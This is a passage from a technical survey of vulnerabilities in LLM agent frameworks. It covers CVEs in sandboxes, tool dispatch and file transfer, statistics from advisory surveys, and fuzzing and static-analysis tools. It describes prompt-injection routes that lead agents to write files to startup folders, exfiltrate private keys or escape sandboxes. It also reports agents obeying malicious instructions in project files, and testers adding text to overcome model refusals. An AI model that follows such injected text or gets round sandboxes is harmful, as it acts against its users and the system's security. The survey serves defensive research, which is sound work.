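Both conditions mean that no harmful input gets through, but checking them requires different knowledge. To check the blocklist, a developer needs to know all of D, including every way to reach a dangerous operation through Python and the installed libraries. Microsoft considers blocklists "inherently fragile" in Python because the language is so flexible. The allowlist only requires the developer to examine A, which is feasible because A contains just a few kinds of comparison and arithmetic.

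The set of dangerous functions can also grow without anyone noticing. A new version of a library may add a function that runs commands, and an existing blocklist won't include it. An allowlist rejects the new function until someone adds it to the list.

Omissions from an allowlist are also easier to notice than omissions from a blocklist. When a developer leaves a harmless operation off an allowlist, a legitimate search fails and somebody complains, whereas a blocklist that omits a dangerous operation appears to work until a researcher or an attacker finds the gap.

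PraisonAI, a framework for teams of agents, had one blocklist for running code directly and another for its default sandbox mode. According to Enginsight's *CVE-2026-39888*, the first list had more than 30 names, but the second had only 11 of them. An attacker could use names missing from the shorter list to escape the sandbox. The developers had already identified those names as dangerous, so the flaw was partly a failure to keep the two lists consistent. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-61447* (2026) reports that, before version 1.6.78, another PraisonAI component ran Python written by the model without validation, import restrictions or a sandbox.

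Langroid, another agent framework, has an agent that answers questions about tables by evaluating expressions the model writes. Its developers added a filter after a flaw with a 2025 CVE number, but NVD's *CVE-2026-25481* reports that attackers could bypass it before version 0.59.32. NVD attributes this to a mistake in the filter's code, and such a mistake can defeat an allowlist as easily as a blocklist. In July 2026, MITRE's *Langroid* (2026) recorded another flaw, fixed in version 0.65.2. If a developer had turned on full evaluation, Langroid only partly isolated the expression from the rest of Python.

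These cases show that a repaired blocklist can fail again soon afterwards. PALChain, for example, had three CVE records in less than eight months. The cases can't be used to estimate how often blocklists fail, because a blocklist receives a CVE number only if someone gets past it.

In many cases, a developer can avoid the choice by not evaluating text as code. NVIDIA's security testers, who have assessed dozens of AI applications, list running model-written code among the most serious problems they keep finding. They recommend that an application identify the action requested in the model's output and match it to a fixed set of permitted functions. In the hotel example, the framework would pass the city to an ordinary function that compares it with each record as text. A quotation mark in the city's name could then no longer end a string early, and the search for L'Aquila would work.

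A fixed set of functions doesn't suit every agent. A company may want an agent to analyze sales figures in ways that nobody planned, for example. For such agents, NVIDIA recommends running the generated code in an isolated sandbox, so security then depends on the sandbox's boundaries.

### A file-transfer function within the model's reach

Semantic Kernel had such a sandbox. Its SessionsPythonPlugin component sent an agent's Python code to isolated sessions in Microsoft's cloud, where the code couldn't touch the machine that ran the agent. Developers still needed to move files in and out of the sessions, so the component also had upload and download functions, which ran on the agent's machine.

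CVE-2026-25592 arose in the .NET edition of Semantic Kernel because the function for downloading files from the sandbox was accidentally marked as a tool for the model. The model could choose where on the agent's machine to save a file, and the function didn't check that location. Without breaking the sandbox's isolation, an attacker who could influence the model could therefore have it create a file in the sandbox and save it to a folder whose programs Windows starts when a user signs in.

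The upload function accepted any path on the agent's machine, so an injected instruction could copy a password file or a private key into the sandbox. Microsoft says this affected both the Python and .NET editions. MITRE's CVE record, *Semantic Kernel has an Arbitrary File Write via AI Agent Function Calling* (2026), lists only the .NET edition, so Python users who relied on it would not have learned about the flaw.

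Microsoft's main fix was to remove the mark that let the model call the download function. This is stronger than any check on the argument, because the attacker can no longer supply an argument. The developer's own code can still call the function, so Microsoft also added a path check. The same file's path can be written in several ways, so the check converts the path to its full standard form before testing whether it lies in a permitted folder. Uploads got similar protection, but developers have to turn it on.

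Developers who had to wait for the upgrade could write their own filter, which is code that Semantic Kernel runs between the model's tool call and the function. MITRE's record suggests using the filter to check the path against a list of allowed ones. The model could still generate a call with any path, but the filter would block calls with paths that aren't on the list.

Withholding a tool from the model prevents its use only if the framework also blocks calls to it. Spring AI, a Java framework, gives the model a list of tools for each request but didn't fully enforce that list when it ran the calls, according to Spring's *DefaultToolCallingManager Global Resolver Fallback Allows Unadvertised Tool Dispatch via Prompt Injection* (2026). Under some conditions, a model could call a tool that the application had for other purposes but had not offered for that request. For example, if the support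 desk offers the refund tool only when a manager is using the agent, a hostile ticket might be able to trigger a refund while an ordinary employee is using it. Spring released fixed versions in August 2026.

### CrewAI's fallback sandbox

CrewAI's developers designed its Code Interpreter Tool to run an agent's Python code in Docker, which isolates programs in containers. If the tool couldn't reach Docker, it switched to a weaker sandbox within Python that relied on a blocklist of modules. Attackers could use a gap in the blocklist to run code outside the sandbox. CERT Coordination Center's *CrewAI contains multiple vulnerabilities including SSRF, RCE and local file read* (2026) describes this flaw and three others, all reported by Porat, who had also found the LangGraph flaws.

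| CVE number | What went wrong | CrewAI's final fix |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-2275 | Code could escape from the fallback sandbox | Removed the tool |
| CVE-2026-2287 | The tool switched to that sandbox if Docker stopped during a run | Removed the tool |
| CVE-2026-2285 | A tool for loading JSON files opened any path | Added path checks |
| CVE-2026-2286 | Search tools fetched any web address | Added address checks |

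An attacker could exploit the flaws only if the agent's developer had turned on code execution or added the tool by hand, and if the attacker could influence the agent directly or through something it read. CERT warns that an attacker could then combine the flaws, for example to steal credentials from files or internal services.

CrewAI pointed out that the tool checked for Docker before each execution and that the documentation described the fallback. It also acknowledged that a silent switch might leave users with less isolation than they expected. An owner who had tested the agent with Docker running would have seen it pass, then received no notice of the switch when Docker later crashed. A tool that fails closed would have stopped working, which is inconvenient but would have alerted the owner to the problem.

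CrewAI first planned to add the missing module to the blocklist, improve the warnings and consider an option to fail closed. By May 20, 2026, it had removed the tool and both of its sandboxes, and it now tells users to run code in an external sandbox service. CERT's note still contains an earlier passage saying that no complete patch exists, but CrewAI's May 20 statement says current releases fix all four flaws. Snyk's *Server-side Request Forgery (SSRF) Affecting crewai package* (2026) lists versions before 1.14.0 as affected by the web address flaw.

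The new checks cover more than 20 tools. The address check is a blocklist that refuses private networks, internal services and the addresses where cloud providers provide credentials, and allows other addresses. An allowlist would be safer, and Mori recommends one for any web address that comes from outside, but a tool that searches the public web can't list every site it may need. Private addresses are also easier to block than dangerous Python code, because internet standards define most of them. The blocklist may still leave gaps, since Mori says that filtering addresses greatly reduced a similar flaw in LangChain's web crawler, CVE-2023-46229, without completely fixing it.

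CrewAI also left a setting that disables the path protection, for developers whose agents need files from unusual places. Owners who have upgraded should check that nobody has used this setting to get an old workflow running.

### Whether the model can be a security boundary

Microsoft concludes from its two cases that "your LLM is not a security boundary". A security boundary is a point where a system enforces a rule no matter what an attacker sends. On this view, developers should treat every argument the model can influence as if the attacker had written it. NVIDIA's *Modeling Attacks on AI-Powered Apps with the AI Kill Chain Framework* gives the same advice: "Assume prompt injection."

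Others see the model as part of the defense. IBM's *How to prevent prompt injection attacks* compares a newer model to a software update and notes that GPT-4 is less susceptible to injection than GPT-3.5. Those models are several generations old, but GPT-5.5's perfect record in the multi-CaMeL tests also suggests that newer models resist injection better.

An attack on the hotel agent works only if the model puts the hostile text into its tool call, and a model trained to resist injection might well refuse. Microsoft demonstrated the attack with a model running on a local machine and gave no success rates for other models. NVIDIA's testers used text-davinci-003, an early OpenAI model, and said that other models would probably need slightly different prompts.

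Severity scores do not account for the possibility that the model will refuse. The CVE records for both Semantic Kernel flaws list a score of 10 and rate the attack's complexity as low. Rating the complexity as high because the model might refuse would lower the score to 8.5, which is still close to critical.

How much a better model helps depends on how often attackers can try. Suppose outsiders send the support desk 120 differently worded hostile tickets in a year, and each independently has a 2% chance of making the model produce the harmful argument. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 91%. If a better model lowers the chance per ticket to 0.05%, the yearly chance falls to about 6%. Both per-ticket rates come from tests of other attacks, so they are only examples. The better model is worth having, but upgrading Semantic Kernel prevents any attack through this flaw, whichever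 model the company uses, provided that the new validator has no gap.

That proviso matters because ordinary code fails too. Semantic Kernel's first validator, CrewAI's fallback sandbox and PALChain's successive blocklists were all meant to be security boundaries, but all had gaps. Once an attacker knows the gap in such a check, the attack can work every time, whereas a model may still refuse. Before researchers found the Semantic Kernel flaws, an exposed agent had little protection beyond the model's resistance to prompt injection and any limits on what its server account could do. A better model also helps against undiscovered flaws, which developers can't yet patch.

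Code is easier to repair than a model. After Microsoft found the gap in the validator, it could change the rule and test the change. When developers try to correct one bad response from a model, they can't be sure that a differently worded ticket won't produce it again.

In addition to safeguards in code, Microsoft recommends filters and careful prompts around the model, and monitoring the server for signs of attack, such as an agent process that suddenly starts a command line. Monitoring matters most when an attack gets past the model, because by then the attacker's code may already be running and the model is no longer involved.

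Some harmful tool calls also pass every syntax check. The patched search tool prevents the city argument from running as code, but if a malicious document causes the model to search for Paris when the user asked for Lyon, every argument is still valid. At the support desk, a refund to the wrong customer can have a valid account number and a permitted amount. When the company lets the agent act without an employee's approval, it relies on the model's judgment.

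LangChain pointed out in 2023 that a model can mistakenly write code that deletes files, even without an attacker. Models with better judgment should make fewer such mistakes, and limited permissions reduce the damage from the rest.

NVIDIA's testers proposed that, in tasks with several steps, an agent should generally not use a tool that requires authorization after it has used any other tool, because by then it is too hard to work out whose authority applies. At the support desk, this rule would stop the agent from sending an email after reading a ticket, which is most of its job. A company that finds this too restrictive has to rely on the model for some decisions, but it can choose which ones. For example, it might let the model word a reply while ordinary code takes the recipient's address from the customer's account.

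In some frameworks, the code that runs tools has accepted requests that no model made, so improving the model would not help. OSV's *CVE-2026-54771* (2026) and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-18236* (2026) describe this type of flaw, which was fixed in some frameworks in July 2026.

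## What surveys of published vulnerabilities show

Researchers collect large numbers of advisories and sort them by type to find out how often flaws like those in LangChain and Semantic Kernel occur. An advisory is a public notice that describes a vulnerability, the affected versions and the fix.

Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, searched GitHub's advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 for terms such as "llm", "openai" and "langchain". They found 295 advisories affecting 133 packages, which they classified by purpose by hand. Of these packages, 84 mainly run or coordinate language models, 16 often support such software, as vector databases do, and 33 have little to do with it. A keyword search can also miss relevant advisories, because a notice about a file-upload flaw in an agent framework may never mention a model.

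### Old weaknesses in new software

Shifat and colleagues found no type of coding mistake specific to language models. The most common CWE category was code injection, with 24 advisories, followed by command injection and unsafe deserialization with 22 each. The top ten also included SQL injection and cross-site scripting (in which a web page runs an attacker's script), both of which web programmers have dealt with for decades.

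Three other surveys found many of the same weaknesses. *SoK* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examined 529 vulnerabilities from 2023 and 2024 in 75 projects, ranging from tools for training models to chat applications. Only 33 of the vulnerabilities were in orchestration frameworks such as LangChain. *Security Debt in LLM Agent Applications* (Shen, Dai and colleagues, 2025) focused on agents and examined 221 vulnerabilities in 50 popular projects. *It's Not Just XSS Anymore*, by Beatriz Costa for the security company Safety, analyzed Python package advisories from the first half of 2026, including 347 for AI tools.

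| Type of flaw | Shifat and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Shen and colleagues | Beatriz Costa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code injection | 8% | 5% | 22% | 8% |
| Path traversal | 6% | 25% | 18% | 12% |
| Unsafe deserialization | 7% | 5% | 1% | Not given |

Some of the differences come from how the researchers grouped the flaws. Wang and colleagues combined five CWE categories under path traversal, in which an attacker makes a program reach files outside the folder it should use. If they had counted only the category in Shifat and colleagues' top ten, their path traversal share would have been 8%. Shen and colleagues reclassified every flaw, because some public records had the wrong CWE category or none. Their high share for code injection may also reflect their focus on agents, many of which have a tool for running code. They collected their sample before Cyata and Porat reported the loading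 flaws in LangChain and LangGraph.

Counting CWE labels is a poor way to discover new types of weakness, because whoever files a record has to choose from an existing list. An unfamiliar flaw would probably get a loosely fitting label or none. In *Security in the Wild*, Gomez-Rangel, Lee and Liu compared 21 advisories for applications built around language models with 29 for inference frameworks. Inference frameworks, such as llama.cpp and vLLM, run a model on local hardware and are not agent frameworks. Of the 29 inference advisories, 15 had no CWE category. Some of those flaws involved features that ordinary software lacks, such as caches that reuse work from earlier prompts. Even so, they concluded that this software doesn't introduce entirely new classes of vulnerability.

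The CWE list has a category for failing to check the output of generative AI, CWE-1426, and Wang and colleagues counted 28 such flaws. These flaws lead to familiar problems, such as SQL injection and cross-site scripting, but the untrusted data now comes from a model.

### Two labels for one flaw

A CWE category describes a mistake in code. OWASP, a foundation that publishes guidance on software security, also lists ten risks for applications that use language models. Two members of Shifat's team independently labeled 100 randomly chosen advisories with the risks in the 2025 edition, using as many labels as applied to each. Their agreement before discussion was good, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.76, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

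| OWASP category | Meaning | Advisories, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Supply Chain | Risks from models, data, tools or packages that come from others | 44 |
| Excessive Agency | The model has too much freedom or too many permissions | 20 |
| Prompt Injection | Input manipulates the model's behavior | 18 |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | Private data leaks | 17 |
| Unbounded Consumption | Uncontrolled use exhausts computing resources or money | 17 |
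| Improper Output Handling | Software uses the model's output without checking it | 12 |
| Data and Model Poisoning | An attacker alters training or retrieval data | 7 |
| Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Flaws in the indexes used for retrieval | 1 |
| System Prompt Leakage | The developer's instructions leak | 0 |
| Misinformation | The model states falsehoods convincingly | 0 |

The Semantic Kernel search flaw fits CWE-94, code injection, because the framework ran a city name as code. It also fits Prompt Injection, because hostile text could make the model supply that name, and Improper Output Handling, because the framework used the name without checking it. In the sample, 37 advisories had more than one OWASP label. Seven of these combined Prompt Injection, Improper Output Handling and Excessive Agency, which cover the complete route from a hostile document to a harmful action.

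A developer who sees only the CWE label knows what kind of mistake to look for, but not whether an attacker can reach it through a document that the agent reads. The OWASP label can show that a model is involved without identifying the mistake. For example, of the 20 advisories labeled Excessive Agency, eight were also in the CWE category for command injection and three were in the category for code injection. GitHub's advisories have no field for whether a model is involved, so researchers have to read each one to find out.

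The Supply Chain category is very broad, and all these advisories concern packages that other developers install, so almost any of them could count as a supply chain risk. The 44% for this category therefore doesn't mean that someone had tampered with 44 packages. The most common CWE categories among these advisories were operating-system command injection, with nine, and missing authentication, with six. The margin of error for the 44% is about 8 percentage points, given that the researchers drew the sample from 260 advisories. Excessive Agency and Prompt Injection differ by only two advisories, so another sample could easily reverse their order.

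The zero for Misinformation is a poor measure of how often models mislead people, because an advisory normally describes a defect in particular versions of a package, and a false answer from a model rarely fits that form.

### How often an attack needs the model

Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, looked for flaws that an attacker can exploit only if a model does something, such as write code that the framework then runs. They started with 2,888 published vulnerabilities in 230 open-source components, and five researchers found 41 such flaws by reading the descriptions, demonstrations and patches. Other surveys report much higher shares of such flaws.

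| Survey | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | The attack needs an action by the model | 41 of 2,888 (1.4%) |
| Wang and colleagues | The flaw's category is unchecked AI output | 28 of 529 (5.3%) |
| Shen and colleagues | The attack involves the model, its prompts or its retrieval system | 82 of 221 (37.1%) |

Shen and colleagues' broader definition explains only part of the gap. Counting only the flaws in which the model's output reaches a parser, a tool or a web page leaves 62 of their 221, or 28%. The choice of projects probably matters more. Ma and colleagues included general machine-learning software, where a flaw may have nothing to do with language models, and left out uncertain cases. Shen and colleagues chose only agent projects, and the most common cause they found, in 52 cases, was software that passed a model's output straight to a tool.

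Even in the agent projects, most of the flaws didn't involve the model, its prompts or its retrieval system. A support desk that switched to a model immune to prompt injection would still need most of the same security updates.

The flaws that do need a model tend to be severe. Ma and colleagues report that 51.2% of the 41 were rated critical, a higher share than in the other groups they compared. However, these ratings, like those of the Semantic Kernel flaws, don't account for the chance that the model will refuse. Twenty of the 41 involved running code or expressions the model wrote, seven involved database queries it wrote, and another seven involved its choice of tools or arguments.

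### Fixes that failed

Fixes existed for 300 of the 529 vulnerabilities that Wang and colleagues surveyed. They judged 24 of these fixes, or 8%, ineffective, and traced 34 later vulnerabilities to those 24. Eleven of the ineffective fixes were for path traversal, where a check has to handle many ways of writing the same file's location. Another was for a LlamaIndex component that ran model-written code. Like LangChain's patches for PALChain, this fix rejected certain patterns in the code and was just as incomplete.

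Shen and colleagues found a much higher failure rate. Developers had tried to address 159 of the 221 vulnerabilities, but 43 of those (27%) remained exploitable. In 17 of the 43, they had only posted a warning or moved the code to an experimental package. Excluding these lowers the rate to about 18%. In 24 cases, they had added a filter that attackers could bypass.

The rest of the gap may come from what each team counted as a failure. Every failed fix in Wang and colleagues' table led to at least one later vulnerability record, so a bad fix that nobody re-examined would have looked successful. The 8% figure is therefore more of a minimum than an estimate.

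Developers had taken no action on the remaining 62 vulnerabilities (28%). They ignored or disputed 52 of the reports and acknowledged a risk in the other ten. Of a tool that turns questions into database queries, a LlamaIndex developer wrote, "There will ALWAYS be exploits when you have something like text to SQL," and said that people who build on the tool must use it safely. A Langflow developer similarly wanted administrators to keep clients from running code. MetaGPT has to run code because it writes and tests software.

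These developers have a point, since a strict allowlist could remove the feature people installed the software to use. But shifting responsibility to users works only if they know they are responsible. Shen and colleagues doubt that many users can configure such tools safely. The person who installs a Langflow component at the support desk may never read the discussion in which its developer declined to secure it.

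Estimates of how long fixes take also vary widely. Shen and colleagues report that developers took a median of 11 days to mitigate a flaw. Gomez-Rangel and colleagues give medians of 41 days for applications and 398.5 for inference frameworks, with averages of 234 and 504. They counted from the release of a vulnerable version to the release of a fixed one, so their figures include the time before anyone noticed the flaw, which can last a year even if developers then respond within days. For 19 flaws whose advisories gave no first affected version, they assumed the flaw dated from the project's first release, which may overstate the delay.

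### Repairs written by AI agents

Ma and colleagues also tested whether AI coding agents could repair the vulnerabilities in their collection. They combined five agents with four models and checked each patch with two sets of tests, one for security and one for normal function. The success rate averaged 10.8% lower than for conventional vulnerabilities. Sixteen of the 20 combinations repaired nothing in at least one category of flaw that needs a model. On average, 72.3% of the patches passed only one of the two sets.

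An earlier version of the collection, LLMCVE, used a broader definition and contained 205 vulnerabilities. The best combination of agent and model tested on that version, OpenHands with GPT-5.2-Codex, repaired 54 of 101 vulnerabilities but only 8 of the 28 that involved prompts. With the much older GPT-4o, OpenHands repaired nine of the 101 and one of the 28. Several successors to GPT-5.2-Codex have since been released, so these rates probably understate what agents can repair now.

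In one failed repair, an agent patched Vanna, a library in which a model writes code to draw charts. The patch blocked the attack but also stopped Vanna from drawing ordinary charts. An agent repairing a LlamaIndex component made the opposite mistake and still let the database run any query the model wrote. LangChain's human developers faced the same choice between blocking attacks and keeping features working in PALChain, so the difficulty is not only a lack of programming skill.

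Agents already contribute to some fixes for published vulnerabilities. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) looks for signs of agent involvement in the code changes linked to GitHub advisories. A change that credits an agent is evidence that the agent took part, but the study doesn't verify who wrote the lines that fixed the flaw.

### Rising counts and uneven scrutiny

The number of advisories for AI software grew quickly in 2026. Beatriz Costa examined all 1,352 advisories that GitHub had reviewed for packages on PyPI between January and June, and found that the share for AI tools rose from 16% to 34%. Of the AI advisories, 71% had a high or critical rating, compared with 45% of the others. Missing or faulty authorization checks made up about a third of the AI flaws.

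The agent framework PraisonAI accounted for 120 of the 347 AI advisories, including 38 published on a single day. When Costa excluded it, the monthly count still rose from 16 to 47, across 20 projects. Without PraisonAI, the share of advisories rated high or critical falls only to about 65%. A single audit therefore did not produce the increase, although several smaller ones could have.

An advisory count combines several things. If a project contains F flaws, researchers find a fraction d of them, and a fraction r of those get an advisory, then the number of advisories is

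A = F × d × r

A rise in the advisory count A may mean that the software got worse, that more people examined it, or that developers became more willing to publish. PraisonAI's sudden bursts of advisories suggest a rise in d. All 120 of its advisories list a fixed version, so the project may be safer than an unexamined project with no advisories. The vendor Safety sells a vulnerability database and has a commercial interest in the trend, but Costa also warns against treating the count as a measure of danger.

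Heavy scrutiny of one project can distort a survey, as happened with OpenClaw. Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026), in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, counted 470 advisories for OpenClaw in eleven weeks, more than Shifat and colleagues found for all 133 packages in about a year. The mix of flaws also changed as more researchers joined. Flaws in the component that decides which commands may run rose from 46 to 77, but their share fell from 24.2% of the first 190 advisories to 16.4% of all 470. That component would have ranked as the weakest in a survey that ended in February, but by April it was third.

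Payment also affects where researchers look. Wang and colleagues took 397 of their 597 candidate vulnerabilities from huntr, a site that pays for reports of flaws in AI software. They kept 529 of the candidates, and 178 of those came from four projects. Ma and colleagues took their list of components from huntr too. The percentages in such surveys describe the projects that attracted researchers, and may not hold for a framework that offers no reward.

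Academic papers are biased toward the model's inputs. In the review by Hossain and colleagues, most papers dealt with those inputs and only 4.7% with the agent's actions, whereas just 2.3% of OpenClaw's advisories concerned the text that the model reads. Shen and colleagues placed 31% of the flaws they studied in the tools that agents use. Hossain and colleagues attribute the pattern in papers to convenience, since testing a prompt injection may require only access to a model, while testing an escape from a sandbox requires a working agent. Advisories report few input flaws because they record defects that a new version can fix, which seldom include a model's tendency to follow hostile text. None of these percentages measures how often attackers use each method.

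None of these surveys counts installations, so a flaw in a package that runs on ten servers adds as much to the count as one in langchain-core. LangChain and its related packages had six advisories in Costa's data, one-twentieth of PraisonAI's total, even though LangChain is downloaded very widely.

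## How researchers find flaws in agent frameworks

The number of advisories for a project depends on who looked for flaws and how. Researchers read the code, use software to trace data through it, or run agents on test inputs. They don't always count the same things as flaws, so a longer list of findings doesn't necessarily mean the method was better.

### Auditing the frameworks directly

Yarden Porat and Shahar Tal of Check Point spent about a year auditing agent frameworks and presented the results at the Black Hat USA security conference on August 5, 2026. Vaughan (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, counts eleven vulnerabilities in six frameworks: LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen, Microsoft's Agent Framework and Google's Agent Development Kit. On Claroty's podcast, Tal gave higher totals of 21 reported findings and 12 assigned CVE numbers. Tal's list of products included Cloudflare's Code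 Mode, the subject of a separate talk, so the two counts probably cover different sets. The nine findings without a CVE number may still be real flaws, because a developer can fix a flaw without publishing a CVE. Cloudflare did this with two flaws that it had confirmed as critical.

Most earlier attacks on agents either got the model to misbehave or exploited a badly built tool. Porat and Tal assumed the injection had already succeeded and studied what the framework then did with the attacker's content. In the support desk example, they would look at how the framework parses, saves and reloads a hostile ticket's text, even if the agent has no email tool to misuse. A flaw in that code can affect many agents built on the framework, whatever tools their developers add.

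Tal said that nearly every framework they examined had a very significant flaw. They chose frameworks they suspected few people had studied, so this isn't a fair estimate for software in general. Most of the flaws were familiar. Unsafe deserialization turned up repeatedly, and Callahan's *Agent Frameworks Fail Security Boundary Test* also lists server-side request forgery and path traversal.

An auditor can follow a suspicion into code that nobody planned to examine. CrewAI called a library function to extract text from PDF files, but that function also processed images, fonts and compressed data with an old, vulnerable parser. Tal doubts that CrewAI's developers knew this. The work on Code Mode also uncovered flaws in Cloudflare Workers, the system that Code Mode and much other software depend on. Such audits are slow. This one took specialists months and covered only a handful of products.

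### Tracing data from source to sink

Static analysis examines code without running it. The analyst marks the sources, where outside data enters the program, and the sinks, which are operations that could do harm if an attacker controlled their input. The analysis tool then searches for paths that data could take from a source to a sink.

*Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to calculate 1+1. The user's message is the source. The model returns a tool call with the argument "1+1", and the framework passes it to a calculator. If the calculator runs its argument as code, that operation is the sink. This request is harmless, but the analyst wants to know whether anything on the path would stop harmful code. A check that accepted only digits and arithmetic signs would make the path safe.

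In an ordinary program, an analyzer can trace a user's message from one line of code to the next. In an agent, it can trace the message only as far as the call to the model, because the model returns new text and the code doesn't show which parts came from the user. The framework then picks a tool by the name in the reply, so the code may contain no direct call to a tool such as a calculator. An analyzer that stops at the model misses flaws that depend on the reply, while one that assumes every message can reach every tool reports many paths that no attacker could use.

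LLMSmith was an early static analyzer for agent frameworks. *A Survey on Large Language Model (LLM) Security and Privacy* (2023) reports that it initially found 13 vulnerabilities in six frameworks, 12 of them allowing remote code execution, and 17 vulnerable applications among 51 tested. When Liu and colleagues later ran it on 20 popular open-source agents, it reported 10 real flaws and 332 false alarms, or about 33 false alarms for each real flaw.

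LLMSmith also missed 25 known flaws in those agents. It missed nine because of indirect calls, such as choosing a tool by name, and the other 16 because it recognized only three functions as sinks. A longer list of sinks would therefore have helped more than a better way of tracing data past the model.

*AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) avoids the gap by starting a new trace after the model, treating the model's replies and the arguments of tool functions as sources. Its analyzer gives a suspicious path a confidence of 0.90 inside a tool function and 0.55 elsewhere. If it recognizes a safety check, it cuts that value to a fifth, so a checked path in a tool scores 0.18, below the 0.30 needed to appear in its report. The analyzer follows data only within a single function, so it can lose track of the calculator's argument if the calculator passes it to a helper function.

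On a test set built by Zhang and colleagues, Agent Audit found 40 of 42 known flaws and raised six false alarms. Two general-purpose analyzers, Semgrep and Bandit, found 10 and 11 with no false alarms. Semgrep found only one of the 22 flaws that were exposed credentials or faulty configurations of tool servers. It came closer to Agent Audit on the other 20, which were the kind of flaw it was designed to find, and found nine of them. The test set contained known flaws and patterns, so the results don't show how many new ones Agent Audit would find.

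### Testing agents while they run

A fuzzer runs a program on many generated inputs and checks for signs of a flaw. Traditional fuzzers make small random changes to structured data, which seldom produces a sentence that would get an agent to use a particular tool. AgentFuzz, the system in *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, uses a model to write the requests. It first lists the sinks in an agent's code and the functions that lead to them. The model uses the names of those functions to write an ordinary request that should make the agent call them. AgentFuzz then runs the agent, measures how close the request came to the sink, and revises it. It reports a flaw only if a harmless test value reaches the sink.

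Later systems look for different problems. AgentDoS (*Autonomy Comes with Costs*) looks for requests that make an agent use up its computing resources. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) looks for sequences of tool calls that are dangerous together. For example, an agent asked to fix a bug might search for a patch, download it, save it and run it. Each step suits the task, but the sequence ends with the agent running code from an unknown source.

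*AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines static analysis with live tests. It maps an agent's components, possible weaknesses and safeguards as a graph, then searches the graph for routes from outside input to a sensitive operation. A model turns each route into a conversation of up to five turns, and the system checks what the agent does in response.

| System | Agents tested | Confirmed flaws | CVE numbers |
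|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFuzz | 20 | 34 | 23 |
| AgentDoS | 20 | 36 | 15 |
| ChainFuzzer | 20 | 365 | – |
| AgentLens | 5 | 44 | 12 |

Triggering a flaw before reporting it greatly reduces false alarms, and Liu and colleagues found none among AgentFuzz's 34 reports. To see what it missed, they examined 83 of the sinks it judged safe and found one real flaw. At that rate, AgentFuzz would have missed about ten flaws across the 828 sinks it tested, though with a single case the number could plausibly be anywhere from one to about fifty. If it missed ten, it found 77% of the flaws it was looking for, rather than the 97% that Liu and colleagues calculate from the flaws already known.

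The missed flaw was in Devika, a coding agent that stored text from one message and let it reach an unsafe function only after a second message. AgentFuzz tests one request at a time, so it is poorly suited to finding injected text that persists. ChainFuzzer looks for data that one tool saves in a file or database and another tool uses later. Wu and colleagues report that 302 of the 365 flaws they found required more than one tool. The total of 365 may not be comparable with AgentFuzz's 34, because several chains of tools can end at the same unsafe function.

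These tests are better evidence of missing checks in the software than of how often attackers would succeed, because an attack that works in testing may not work on the first attempt against a real agent. Liu and colleagues could exploit all 34 flaws, but 14 required additional text to overcome the model's refusal or its instructions, and five required escaping a sandbox. The agents ran on GPT-4o, and a newer model might refuse more often. ChainFuzzer revised its test inputs when the model resisted, which raised the share that worked from 18% to 89%.

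Lv and colleagues compared AgentLens, AgentFuzz and Agent Audit on the same two agents. In Langflow, AgentLens found 11 flaws, AgentFuzz three and Agent Audit none. In Aider, a coding agent, AgentLens found eight, AgentFuzz none and Agent Audit three. None of the 30 requests that AgentFuzz generated for Aider reached a sink, and Agent Audit's reports for Langflow included dummy keys in test files. AgentLens's developers ran the comparison, but it suggests that Agent Audit's score on its test set was a poor guide to its performance on these projects.

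AgentLens's total also depends on a broad definition of a flaw. At least six of its 12 CVE records describe a model following malicious instructions in a project file, a code comment or a tool's output, or writing unsafe database code to comply with a project's guidelines. Porat and Tal would have investigated such an injection further before counting it as a finding.

### Scanning hundreds of tool servers

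Many agents get their tools from separate programs that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to tools. *ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026) tested 273 of these tool servers. Its fuzzer calls the tools directly, without the agent's model, on the assumption that an attacker may control any argument.

A file tool that opens the wrong file doesn't crash, so the fuzzer can't rely on crashes to detect the failure. ToFu instead uses the description that each tool already provides for models. If an argument is described as a file within the workspace, ToFu checks whether the tool will open files outside it. A model selects checks from a fixed set of 74 and helps write the initial inputs, but ordinary code determines whether the tool failed.

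ToFu produced 508 candidate flaws. The researchers rejected 103 as harmless and removed 152 duplicates, which left 253 flaws in 118 servers. About 20% of the candidates were false alarms, which is much lower than LLMSmith's 97% but still high enough that a person must check them.

In 115 of the 253 flaws, a tool returned dangerous input without making it safe to display, and another 58 let an attacker put false lines in a log. These two kinds do serious damage only if another program displays the output or someone relies on the log. The others included 64 path traversal flaws, seven cases of server-side request forgery, five of data exfiltration and three of command injection. A further step would be to show that an attacker could get a model to send the harmful arguments.

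The 118 affected servers are 43% of those tested, but that share may not apply to tool servers in general. The researchers started with 1,404 popular servers that offered tools, but couldn't test most of them because they didn't build, needed a login the researchers didn't have, or failed for other reasons. Servers that run without an account may differ from those that connect to a company's private systems.

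Static analysis can examine software that a fuzzer can't get running. On one server, ToFu called all 123 tools, but only one call succeeded because the others needed a login. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged seven of that server's tools without running them. Running tools can also cause damage. During the tests, one server deleted files outside its workspace and another closed terminal sessions it hadn't opened.

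### AI systems as vulnerability researchers

Most of these systems use a language model for part of the search. AgentLens relies on one the most, using Claude Opus 4.6 to look for weaknesses and write the tests. It found flaws in the MetaGPT framework that led to three CVE records. Its audits took an average of 40 minutes per agent.

The software around the model made a large difference. Lv and colleagues tested AgentLens on 20 known flaws in OpenClaw, and it found 15 with no false alarms. Claude Opus 4.6 alone found two in each of two runs and none in a third. Newer models would probably do better alone.

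Ananto and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 review each tool once, and it flagged 119 of the 273 servers, including 71 of the 118 in which ToFu had found flaws. Nobody checked the other 48 flagged servers by hand, so they could be false alarms or contain flaws that ToFu couldn't reach.

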